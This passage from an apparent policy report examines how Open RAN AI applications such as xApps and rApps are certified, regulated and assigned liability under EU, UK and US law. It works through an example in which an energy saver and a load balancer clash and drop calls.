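Operators may not have the resources to run all these tests, and small vendors cannot demonstrate their products to every possible customer. The Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT) gives both as reasons for certification in its *Open RAN Certification Principles* of January 2025. Its members are governments, including those of Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US.

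Its principles are advice on how to build a scheme. The O-RAN ALLIANCE already issues certificates and badges, and the operators' association GSMA runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). In 2021 the European Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to prepare a scheme for 5G.

| Scheme | Who tests | What they test | Who accepts the result | Are xApps, rApps or combinations covered? |
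|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN certificates and badges | Laboratories approved by the O-RAN ALLIANCE | One product, two connected products or a whole system | Operators, if they choose to | No badge is designed for two applications on one RIC |
| GCOT principles | Accredited laboratories | Conformance, interoperability, performance and security | Buyers, including governments that require certified products | The scope names units and interfaces, not applications |
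| NESAS | Auditors and accredited laboratories | The manufacturer's development process and the product's security | Operators and some national authorities | The tests are for standard network equipment |
| EU 5G scheme | Accredited bodies in the member states | Security of 5G products and suppliers' processes | All member states | Not settled, as the EU had not adopted the scheme by the end of 2025 |

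The O-RAN laboratories, called Open Testing and Integration Centres, include the Virginia Tech laboratory that tested an arbiter on real radio signals. A certificate shows that a single product conforms to an O-RAN specification. An interoperability badge shows that two products work together across an O-RAN interface, and an end-to-end badge covers a complete system. The interoperability badge does not apply to the energy saver and the load balancer, because they have no such interface between them and affect each other only through the network. An end-to-end test could include a RIC with both applications installed, but the result would apply only to that setup and those versions.

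The ALLIANCE has also been working on a Security Assurance Program since September 2024 and planned to publish the first version in 2025. The program builds on security tests that include xApps, so it could give a buyer evidence about how well an individual application resists attack, though not about whether it would cause dropped calls.

GCOT wants industry to lead certification and asks governments not to run their own schemes. It suggests separate tiers for private networks, larger businesses and national operators, with stricter tests at each level. It says a certificate from an accredited laboratory in one country should count equally in others, and laboratories should publish detailed results as well as a pass or fail. When GCOT wrote this, there were no agreed criteria for accrediting laboratories. The proposal also depends on operators choosing to require certificates when they buy.

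Under NESAS, auditors examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its equipment, and a laboratory tests the equipment against 3GPP security specifications. Germany's cybersecurity authority issues national certificates based on the scheme. Alimohammadi and colleagues think NESAS would need adapting to O-RAN's mixture of suppliers, services and control loops.

The planned EU scheme draws on NESAS and would make one certificate valid throughout the EU. It would be voluntary unless other legislation made it compulsory, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security requirements on manufacturers directly. Progress has been slow, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the underlying law to speed up the preparation of such schemes.

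### 190 pairs and 1,140 triples

Certifying combinations of applications would address the main gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty applications make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each vendor updates its application once a month, and each update has to be tested with the 19 other applications, that makes 20 × 19 = 380 pair tests a month. This is twice the number of pairs because either member of a pair can change. Testing triples would add 3,420 tests a month.

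One test network could finish the 380 pair tests in about 63 hours at ten minutes per test, the minimum length of a measurement run in the follow-up to PACIFISTA. But applications may clash only in certain conditions. Repeating the tests under 50 combinations of traffic, movement and radio conditions would occupy more than four test networks day and night for the pairs, and another 39 for the triples.

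Integrating active antenna units now takes weeks instead of months, according to an estimate by Mark Reudink of the research organisation Battelle, reported in *Open RAN's AI era puts interoperability and testing in focus* (Tomás, 2026). This hardware example gives some idea of the present pace, and a process that takes weeks is of little use for an application that changes monthly.

A general certification body has a harder task than an operator because it does not know which applications a customer will combine. The 88 rApps in Ericsson's catalogue make 3,828 pairs. An operator with ten of them has to test only 45 pairs, with its own settings and traffic. This is a strong argument for having outside laboratories test individual products and having the operator or its platform vendor test combinations.

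### Ways to test less

PACIFISTA shows one way to reduce the work. Twenty monthly updates need 20 new sets of profiles. If each set covers 50 conditions at ten minutes each, profiling would take about a week on one test network. The prototype produces a conflict report in about 20 seconds, so even 380 reports would take about two hours. The operator could then use its remaining test time on the pairs with the highest severity index. It should also test pairs that affect the same safety-related KPI, whatever their index, since the index can miss harm that arises only when the two controllers run together.

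Narrower permissions reduce the harm an application can do and can make some combinations safe without any test, but they also remove some of the application's benefit. In the evening example, the load balancer gave the neighbouring cell a bonus of 8 dB, so the phone stayed there after the power cut. If the operator had capped the bonus at 5 dB, the neighbour would at first have counted as −108 + 5 = −103 dBm, which beats the crowded cell's −105 dBm, so the phone would still have moved. After the power cut, the neighbour would have counted as −106 dBm, and the network would have handed the phone back, though the call might still have dropped before the handover finished. A cap of 2 dB would have kept the phone in the crowded cell throughout, but then the load balancer could not have helped it.

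An operator can also release an update in stages, starting with a few cells and reversing it if KPIs get worse. Li and colleagues mention a workflow that first tests an xApp's proposed actions in an emulated network. Small trials find frequent problems but often miss rare ones. If a combination causes a serious failure in one cell out of 10,000 on an average evening, a two-week trial in 50 cells, or 700 cell-evenings, has only about a 7 percent chance of including a failure. The same fault would cause about 35 failures an evening on a network of 350,000 cells, the size of Rakuten's.

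Somebody has to decide which changes require a retest. GCOT recommends recertification particularly after major updates, with the need judged by risk. A vendor that retrains its model every week may never issue a major update, yet after a few months the application may act very differently from the version that the laboratory tested. An update to the load balancer can also make an old test of the energy saver irrelevant, even if the energy saver itself has not changed. The energy saver's vendor may not know about the update, but the operator can, because it runs both applications.

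### Can a certifier be liable?

If a certified application contributes to a failed emergency call, the victim or the operator may try to claim damages from the certifier. The best-known European precedent concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled them with industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system, as EU medical device law required. TÜV Rheinland announced its factory visits in advance and did not inspect the implants or PIP's business records. PIP became insolvent after the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, then sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros.

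In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to meet their obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that whether patients could claim damages for a certifier's failure depended on national law.

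National courts have since reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no evidence that required it to do more. In 2020, in another patient's case, the same court accepted that a certifier can in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 and held it liable to a group of women.

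A caller whose emergency call failed would probably have a weaker case against an Open RAN laboratory than patients with PIP implants had against the implants' certifier. EU law required that certification to protect patients, while O-RAN certificates and NESAS are voluntary and mainly inform operators. An operator that relied on a certificate might have a better claim than the caller, but the laboratory's contract is usually with the vendor and may limit what the laboratory owes to others.

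A certifier's duty also depends on what it agreed to check. If a laboratory certified only that the energy saver uses the E2 interface correctly, it can say that its finding was true even on the evening when the calls dropped. Its position would be worse if its certificate covered the effect on calls and it had ignored several operators' reports of trouble with load balancers. A laboratory that certified the two applications as a pair would take on the risk it avoids by testing them separately. Unless somebody pays it enough to accept that risk, it has good reason to keep its certificates narrow, which leaves the operator to judge the combination.

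## Whom do regulators hold responsible?

A regulator that investigates the failed emergency call will go to the operator first. Telecoms law places duties on the company that provides the network or the service, and that company can't transfer them to a supplier by contract. Newer EU laws also place duties directly on software makers, but most of these duties concern cybersecurity, and neither the energy saver nor the load balancer was hacked.

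### The operator's duties

In the EU, operators' main security duties come from the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health and telecoms. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024. Many were late, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a conflict between two applications can cause one. The operator has to manage such risks, including those in its supply chain. It must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and how that supplier develops its software. Because this duty is limited to direct suppliers, an operator has to look into the vendor of an rApp, but the directive doesn't expressly require it to find out who trained the model inside.

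The operator's senior managers must approve the security measures and oversee them, and national law must allow them to be held liable for breaches. For all but small operators, the maximum fine must be at least 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An operator that learns of a significant incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to other people. A fault affecting forty users in one cell would hardly be severe disruption, but if one of them lost a call to an ambulance service, that might count as considerable damage.

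A separate law, the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, requires member states to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. The Code makes no exception for interruptions that start with a supplier's software.

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 defines the problem more broadly. A "security compromise" includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network or service, so dropped calls can count even if every cell stays on the air. Providers must identify and reduce the risks of such compromises and prepare for them to occur. The Act's main duties took effect on 1 October 2022, together with detailed regulations. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to 10 percent of its relevant turnover. Someone harmed by a breach can also sue the provider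 if Ofcom consents.

The UK regulations require supervision at board level. Providers must also keep records of access to "security critical functions" for at least 13 months. A function is security critical if it could materially affect the whole network or a large part of it, so the term probably covers a RIC. These records would preserve some of the evidence needed to trace a failure, but they would not log every application's requests. A code of practice, first issued in December 2022, gives more technical detail. It isn't binding in itself, but Ofcom must take it into account.

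US reporting rules depend more on numbers. Under the long-standing outage rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a mobile operator must notify the agency within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage, then file an initial report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. The main threshold is an outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affects 900,000 user minutes. The operator estimates user minutes by multiplying the number of disabled large cell sites by the average number of users per site and the length of the outage in minutes. For example, 100 disabled sites with 300 users each reach the threshold after 30 minutes.

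This method would miss the evening example. The FCC's definition of an outage includes a significant loss of quality, but the method counts disabled sites, and both cells in the example kept working. Clashing applications could drop calls across a city without reaching this threshold. The FCC also treats outage reports as confidential by default, so a vendor could not easily learn from them that its product had clashed with another product at a different operator.

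### Outsourcing the work but not the duty

According to NIS2's preamble, the duties apply whether an operator maintains its systems itself or outsources the work. An operator that lets a platform vendor run its RIC therefore still has to manage the risks and report incidents. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the operator learns of an incident, so the operator needs a contract that obliges the vendor to report incidents to it promptly.

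The UK regulations require a provider to reduce the risks that arise from its suppliers' acts and omissions, and to use its contracts to make suppliers take appropriate measures. The provider must also have a written plan for keeping the network running if a supplier stops delivering. Such a plan would matter to an operator whose RIC vendor leaves the market, as VMware did. The government can restrict the use of equipment from particular vendors on national security grounds, but here too it directs its orders at the providers.

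In the US, section 217 of the Communications Act treats the acts and failures of a carrier's agents, and of anyone else acting for the carrier, as the carrier's own. A vendor that operates an rApp on the operator's behalf seems to fit this description. A vendor that sold a copy of its software last year and has had no access since is harder to describe as acting for the operator, but in that case the operator is running the software itself.

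Government advice on Open RAN follows the same pattern. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group's *Open RAN Security Report* (2023) makes vendors responsible for secure design, development and testing, and the operator responsible for finding and handling security incidents once the network is running. During procurement, the parties are supposed to agree on their roles and responsibilities by contract. The report isn't law, so a vendor can refuse to agree without breaking any rule.

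### When the vendor has duties of its own

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to "products with digital elements", entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the other main duties start on 11 December 2027.

An xApp that a vendor sells separately is almost certainly such a product. The definition covers software, including components sold separately, if its expected use involves a connection to a device or network. The manufacturer is the company that develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Whom regulators hold responsible therefore depends on how the operator obtains the xApp.

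| Arrangement | Manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| A vendor sells an xApp under its own name | The application vendor |
| A platform vendor sells another company's xApp under its own brand | The platform vendor |
| An operator writes an xApp only for its own network | Nobody, because no product reaches the market |
| A vendor runs an rApp purely as a cloud service | Probably nobody, though NIS2 may apply to the vendor |

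A manufacturer has to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, list its software components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The RIC itself may face a stricter assessment, because the Act classifies network management systems as "important" products. Other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive, determine whether a manufacturer must compensate a victim.

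The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. It does not cover the evening example, because vendor A's energy saver performed poorly at that moment without being insecure. It lowered a cell's power because its measurements were out of date.

The cloud-service row matters because vendors have begun to sell rApps as subscriptions. Under NIS2, a company that remotely manages or maintains a customer's systems can be a managed service provider, with its own duties to manage risks and report incidents. But NIS2 generally exempts small providers. A start-up with 20 employees that runs its rApp only as a service might therefore fall outside both laws, even though it keeps control of the model after the sale. The operator would still be responsible for what the rApp does.

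The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate medium and large managed service providers and let regulators designate "critical suppliers" whose failure could disrupt essential services. Supplying a mobile operator would not by itself make a RIC vendor a critical supplier, even though the description seems to fit. This is because the bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, while mobile operators' security duties come from the telecoms legislation. The bill's main duties also depend on further regulations.

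In January 2026 the Commission proposed two more laws. The Digital Networks Act would replace the communications code with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. A revised Cybersecurity Act would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers from outside the bloc and would require mobile operators to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Neither is binding until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The supplier rules concern espionage and foreign control, so they would not address an energy saver and a load balancer from two trusted European companies.

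### Does the AI Act treat these applications as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties for ordinary AI products apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities (electricity, gas, heating and water). Whether a radio application is high-risk depends mainly on what "safety component" means.

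Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, people's health and safety, or property. The infrastructure must be able to function without them. One example is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Systems used only for cybersecurity do not count.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

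- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The amended Act also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. But the next paragraph includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Whether an energy-saving controller is excluded depends on which paragraph prevails.

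The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents physical harm. The draft places systems that optimise a network or predict its load outside the high-risk category.

| Application | Purpose | Under the draft guidelines | Under the amended Act |
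|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saver | Use less electricity | Not high-risk | Not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Load balancer | Relieve crowded cells | Not high-risk | Not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Emergency-call prioritiser | Keep emergency calls connected | Probably not high-risk | Probably a safety component |

The case for classing the energy saver as high-risk is that a faulty version could leave a district without coverage, and some people there may need an ambulance. The draft's road traffic examples support this argument, since they class a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic and gives advice. An xApp resembles the traffic-light controller because it changes settings itself. However, almost any software in a mobile network could delay an emergency call if it failed badly enough.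 If that were enough to make software high-risk, the exclusion for optimisation would have little effect in telecoms. The Commission's reading is therefore the more likely one for ordinary optimisers, though the wording of the amended Act does not settle the point.

Unlike the first two, the third application is meant to reduce a risk to people's health, because it reserves radio capacity for emergency calls. The network can run without it, as recital 55 requires. Under the draft, it would probably still be excluded because it protects callers and not the physical network, but this reading omits the recital's reference to health and safety. Assessors following the draft should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A phone can often place an emergency call over another operator's network, but that is little help to someone whose call drops partway through.

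A separate entry in Annex III, point 5(d), covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching help. The European Commission excludes systems that only carry emergency call traffic, reasoning that they may affect availability but are not inherently responsible for harm. An application that gives every emergency call the same priority over ordinary traffic should therefore fall outside this entry. An application that analysed what callers said and gave capacity to the most urgent cases would probably fall within it.

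In the Commission's view, point 2 also requires that the system be intended for an operator that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these companies. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same AI system falls outside the rules if a company without that status uses it. The operator does not have to tell the vendor about its status and can instead demand a product that meets the high-risk requirements. A vendor that receives no such demand may not know whether it needs to comply.

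An application could also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as radio equipment. The Omnibus has narrowed this route by excluding products that need an outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or interference issues that do not affect health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge in their general part that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until a case reaches the court, vendors make the first decision about whether their systems are high-risk, and they also define each system's intended purpose. Advertising a load balancer as protecting emergency calls makes high-risk status more likely, so vendors have a reason to advertise only speed and efficiency.

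### Who is the provider of a high-risk application?

For a high-risk application, the vendor is normally the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". The provider manages the product's risks, documents it, builds in logging and human oversight, and checks that it meets the requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider can do this check without an outside laboratory. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

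Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An operator that bought the load balancer as an optimiser and then reconfigured it to protect emergency calls could become the provider. It would then need information that only the original vendor can supply about how the product was built and where it fails.

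The European Parliament and Council have spelled out what the original vendor must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor doesn't have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A careful vendor will include that statement in every contract, so the operator could become responsible for a system it has no legal right to examine.

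Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Since the Omnibus, a company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A vendor whose emergency-call application relies on another company's model would need such an agreement. Vendors A and B would not need one with each other, because neither product is part of the other, even though both control the same phones' connections.

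None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Applications on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. An rApp launched in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years, unless an update counts as a significant change. It is unclear how often retraining a model would count as one, which matters to vendors that retrain frequently. National authorities will supervise AI in critical infrastructure, even where one company built both the application and the general-purpose model behind it.

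### Reporting failures that are not security breaches

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has 10 days to report a death, 2 days for an infrastructure disruption and 15 days for most other serious incidents, unless another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting. Unlike NIS2, the rule makes the application vendor primarily responsible for reporting. The operator must tell the vendor immediately if it identifies a serious incident.

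Few network failures would meet the test for infrastructure, because an operator can usually restore a radio setting within minutes or hours. Even a national outage might count as serious but not irreversible. If somebody died because an emergency call failed, the test for harm to health could still apply. The vendor would then have to report as soon as it established, or even suspected, that its system had caused the death, without waiting for the 10-day deadline. If the attribution method can identify the wrong application, there would be room for dispute about when the duty to report began.

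*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) criticises the threshold for missing common problems such as a model whose performance slowly gets worse. Avinash Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications, and the study uses India as an example of a country without a general AI law. India's telecoms, cybersecurity and data protection rules already require reports of attacks and data breaches, but those reports do not cover a load balancer that makes service worse without a breach.

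One proposal would create a new category, the telecommunications AI incident. It would cover any event involving AI systems in a network that directly or indirectly disrupts or degrades service, misuses network resources or data, introduces bias or unpredictable outcomes, or harms people, property or the environment. An event would count even if nobody acted maliciously. An existing government body would collect the reports in a standard format, and reporting would be mandatory for high-risk failures.

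The definition would cover the evening example because it refers to AI systems in the plural and does not require any one of them to malfunction. The AI Act, by contrast, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system". But unpredictable outcomes are so common in a radio network that operators could file thousands of reports about trivial events, so a regulator would need a threshold between this definition and the AI Act's. An operator can also report an AI incident only if it realises that AI was involved, so a fault that its staff attribute to the weather would not be recorded as an AI incident. Still, such records would give researchers evidence they lack about how often these applications harm real users.

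Other jurisdictions with laws on AI in infrastructure have not filled this gap. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's right to own and use computing resources. It also requires the deployer of a critical AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to write a risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is a legal duty, unlike the US Department of Homeland Security's voluntary framework of roles, but it falls on the deployer and not on the companies that supply the AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names energy, drinking water and transport among its areas of high-impact AI. It does not name telecoms networks, although the government can add areas by decree.

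### When every application complies

Both applications could have been fully compliant on the evening of the dropped calls, each with a valid signature, no known vulnerabilities and a correct classification as an ordinary optimiser. The operator would still have to answer to its regulator, and in the UK it would be hard to argue that a clash between two applications it chose to install is not a risk to performance. However, none of these laws expressly requires an operator to test applications together, record which parameters affect which KPIs, or set an order of priority for its arbiter. Regulators would have to derive these duties from general words like "appropriate" and "proportionate".

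Two provisions come close to addressing combinations of controllers. The first is in the Cyber Resilience Act, which from December 2027 will require manufacturers to minimise their products' negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. On a generous reading, this could include an energy saver's effect on a neighbouring cell. But manufacturers apply this cybersecurity requirement based on their own assessment of cybersecurity risks. A vendor that had never seen the load balancer running alongside its energy saver would have little reason to include it in that assessment.

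The AI Act comes closer, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The monitoring duty does not apply to the vendors of the energy saver and the load balancer if those systems are not high-risk. To analyse interactions, the provider of a high-risk emergency-call application would need data about its competitors' requests, which only the operator or the platform vendor can supply.

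Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would also treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint purpose or output materially influences a decision. This rule extends to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose, and it prevents a company from avoiding regulation by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The energy saver and the load balancer have no common purpose, so the rule doesn't fit them.

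If one company sold the RIC, the arbiter and both applications together under its own name, it would be the manufacturer of the whole package under the Cyber Resilience Act and would have to assess the security risks of the components it included. An operator that buys the same parts from four vendors and assembles them for its own use places no new product on the market, so no company is the manufacturer of the combination.

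## Who pays for the damage?

A fine goes to the state, so a caller whose emergency call failed has to bring a separate claim to get compensation. The operator is the obvious first target because it is usually the only company in the network that has a contract with the caller. The operator can then try to recover from the vendors what it paid. How much anyone recovers depends on the kind of loss.

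| Loss | Example | Claim against the operator | Claim against a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | An ambulance comes late and the patient gets worse | Contract or negligence | Product liability or negligence |
| A consumer's property or data | A kitchen fire spreads because the call to the fire service drops | Contract or negligence | Product liability or negligence |
| Business loss | A courier firm misses an evening's orders | Contract, usually with a cap | Rarely any, unless the firm has a contract with the vendor |

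A customer who only loses a call has little to claim. German telecoms law gives consumers nothing for a few dropped calls in one evening. It entitles them to a daily payment, starting at 5 euros, only if their service fails completely and the operator has not fixed the fault two days after they report it.

Businesses can lose far more, but English and German courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial loss without injury or property damage. The courier firm therefore has to rely on its contract. German law also caps an operator's liability for financial losses at 12,500 euros per customer and 30 million euros per event, unless the operator acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The per-event cap reduces payments once more than 2,400 customers claim the maximum.

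### What the operator can recover from its vendors

Contracts between operators and RIC vendors are rarely public, but published cloud terms commonly offer service credits and cap liability. Amazon, whose cloud hosts some of Ericsson's rApps, promises in its standard terms that its servers in a region will be available 99.99 percent of the time. If availability falls below that but stays at 99 percent or more, the customer gets a credit of 10 percent of the monthly charge. An hour's outage in a 30-day month (99.86 percent availability) would earn that credit. The customer agreement excludes liability for lost profits and revenue, and caps Amazon's total liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

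Suppose vendor A licenses its energy saver on similar terms for 300,000 euros a year, and its clashes with the load balancer cost the operator 2 million euros in one evening: 800,000 in compensation to business customers and 1.2 million in future revenue from customers who leave. The operator gets no service credit, because the energy saver was available all evening. The contract excludes lost revenue, so the operator can't recover the 1.2 million, and the cap reduces the remaining 800,000 to 300,000. To recover even that, the operator has to show that vendor A broke the contract, which is difficult if the product did what its specification promised.

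English courts have traditionally read exclusions of "indirect or consequential loss" narrowly, so these may not cover profits lost as an ordinary result of the breach. Vendors therefore tend to list lost profits and revenue separately.

An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Software vendors commonly offer one for claims that their code infringes a patent or copyright. The operator in the example would need one for injuries that the application causes when it runs alongside other vendors' products. A vendor that has never seen those products has good reason to refuse. Even if the vendor agrees, the indemnity may be subject to the same cap as its other liabilities, and the operator can recover only what the vendor is able to pay.

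Courts will not enforce some caps on liability. In England, a company cannot exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and many other limits in standard terms have to be reasonable, though these rules do not cover some international contracts. In Germany, a company cannot exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and courts generally reject standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

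New York's highest court applied a similar rule in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992). A fire-alarm company had failed to pass on alarm signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and the court held that its contract could not protect it if it had been grossly negligent. An arbiter's failure to stop one unforeseen conflict would probably not amount to gross negligence, but a platform vendor that ignored months of reports about the same conflict might be found grossly negligent.

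### Which companies count as manufacturers

None of these caps binds an injured caller who sues under product liability law. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what they owe the victim. The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs a copy or uses it over the cloud.

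It therefore covers some companies that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may not. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a vendor that runs its rApp purely as a cloud service. The definition also includes companies that make a product for their own use, such as an operator that writes an xApp for its own network.

An operator that assembles a RIC, an arbiter and several applications might also count as the manufacturer of the combination. A claimant could argue that the operator produced this system for its own use and put it into service. The operator would answer that it bought finished products and sells a service, and the directive does not cover services as such. No court has settled the point. If the claimant's argument succeeded, the caller could claim for a defect in the combination without proving which part was at fault.

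The platform vendor may also be liable for other companies' applications. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's connection to its product. Making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not count as consent. A platform vendor therefore faces little risk of liability if it only supports the open interfaces. The risk is higher if it approves each xApp and presents it as part of its own platform, and intermediate if it lists the xApp in a catalogue.

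When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Somebody else's mistake does not reduce what it owes the victim, so a vendor with a defective application may have to pay in full even if the operator configured the arbiter badly. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek a contribution from that company.

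### What the directive compensates

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. It does not cover the courier firm's missed orders. The victim does not have to bring the claim personally. A health insurer that pays for the caller's treatment and takes over the claim, for example, can sue vendor A.

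The new directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. An energy saver already on sale before then stays under the 1985 directive, which left room for dispute about whether software was a product. A substantial modification brings it under the new rules. Under the preamble, an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as one, so a vendor that retrains its model every month may bring its product under the new rules without noticing.

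Member states had until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

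If a country misses the deadline, a caller there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the caller may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Is either application defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other products likely to be used with it will foreseeably affect it. This helps the caller, because vendor A can expect to find a load balancer on almost any RIC.

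The energy saver cut power using outdated measurements. Checking the current load would have cost little and prevented the drop, so the case for a defect is fairly strong. Vendor A would reply that no mobile network keeps every call connected, and that it sold the product to a professional operator with an arbiter to catch such conflicts.

The case against the load balancer is weaker but could still succeed. The load balancer left the phone with a signal only 2 decibels above the minimum, so little that a passing lorry could wipe out the margin, and its bonus then kept the phone in the weaker cell. Vendor B would say that the call held until somebody else cut the power.

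Whether the arbiter is defective depends on what information it had. If the operator's records linked the neighbour's power and the offset to dropped calls, and the arbiter still let both commands through, the platform vendor would need a good explanation. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, but an arbiter differs somewhat because it also settles disputes that endanger nobody. If nobody had recorded the link, or the operator had switched detection off, it would be much harder to call the arbiter defective.

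Vendors can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The defence would be little help to vendor A in any country, because researchers have already published work on conflicts between energy savers and other applications. It could work if the defect came from a dependency that nobody had described.

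A court might still find each product safe enough by itself. Joint liability would then not help the caller, because it applies only to companies that are each liable.

### Proving the claim

Normally the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive eases this in several ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence, and courts can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes a defect.
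- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

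The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The last is the most useful to the caller, because showing that proof is too difficult does not require explaining how the AI works. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this rule, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that.

The duty to disclose evidence falls on the defendant, and the European Union left disclosure by third parties to national law. A caller who sues only vendor A might not get the request log, because the operator or the platform vendor holds it. Suing all of them would be safer.

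Even with the log, the caller has to show that the dropped call caused the injury. If the caller redialled and got through 30 seconds later, the delay may have made no medical difference. The presumptions can help the caller show this link, but the vendor could rebut them with evidence from the ambulance service.

### Was the operator careless?

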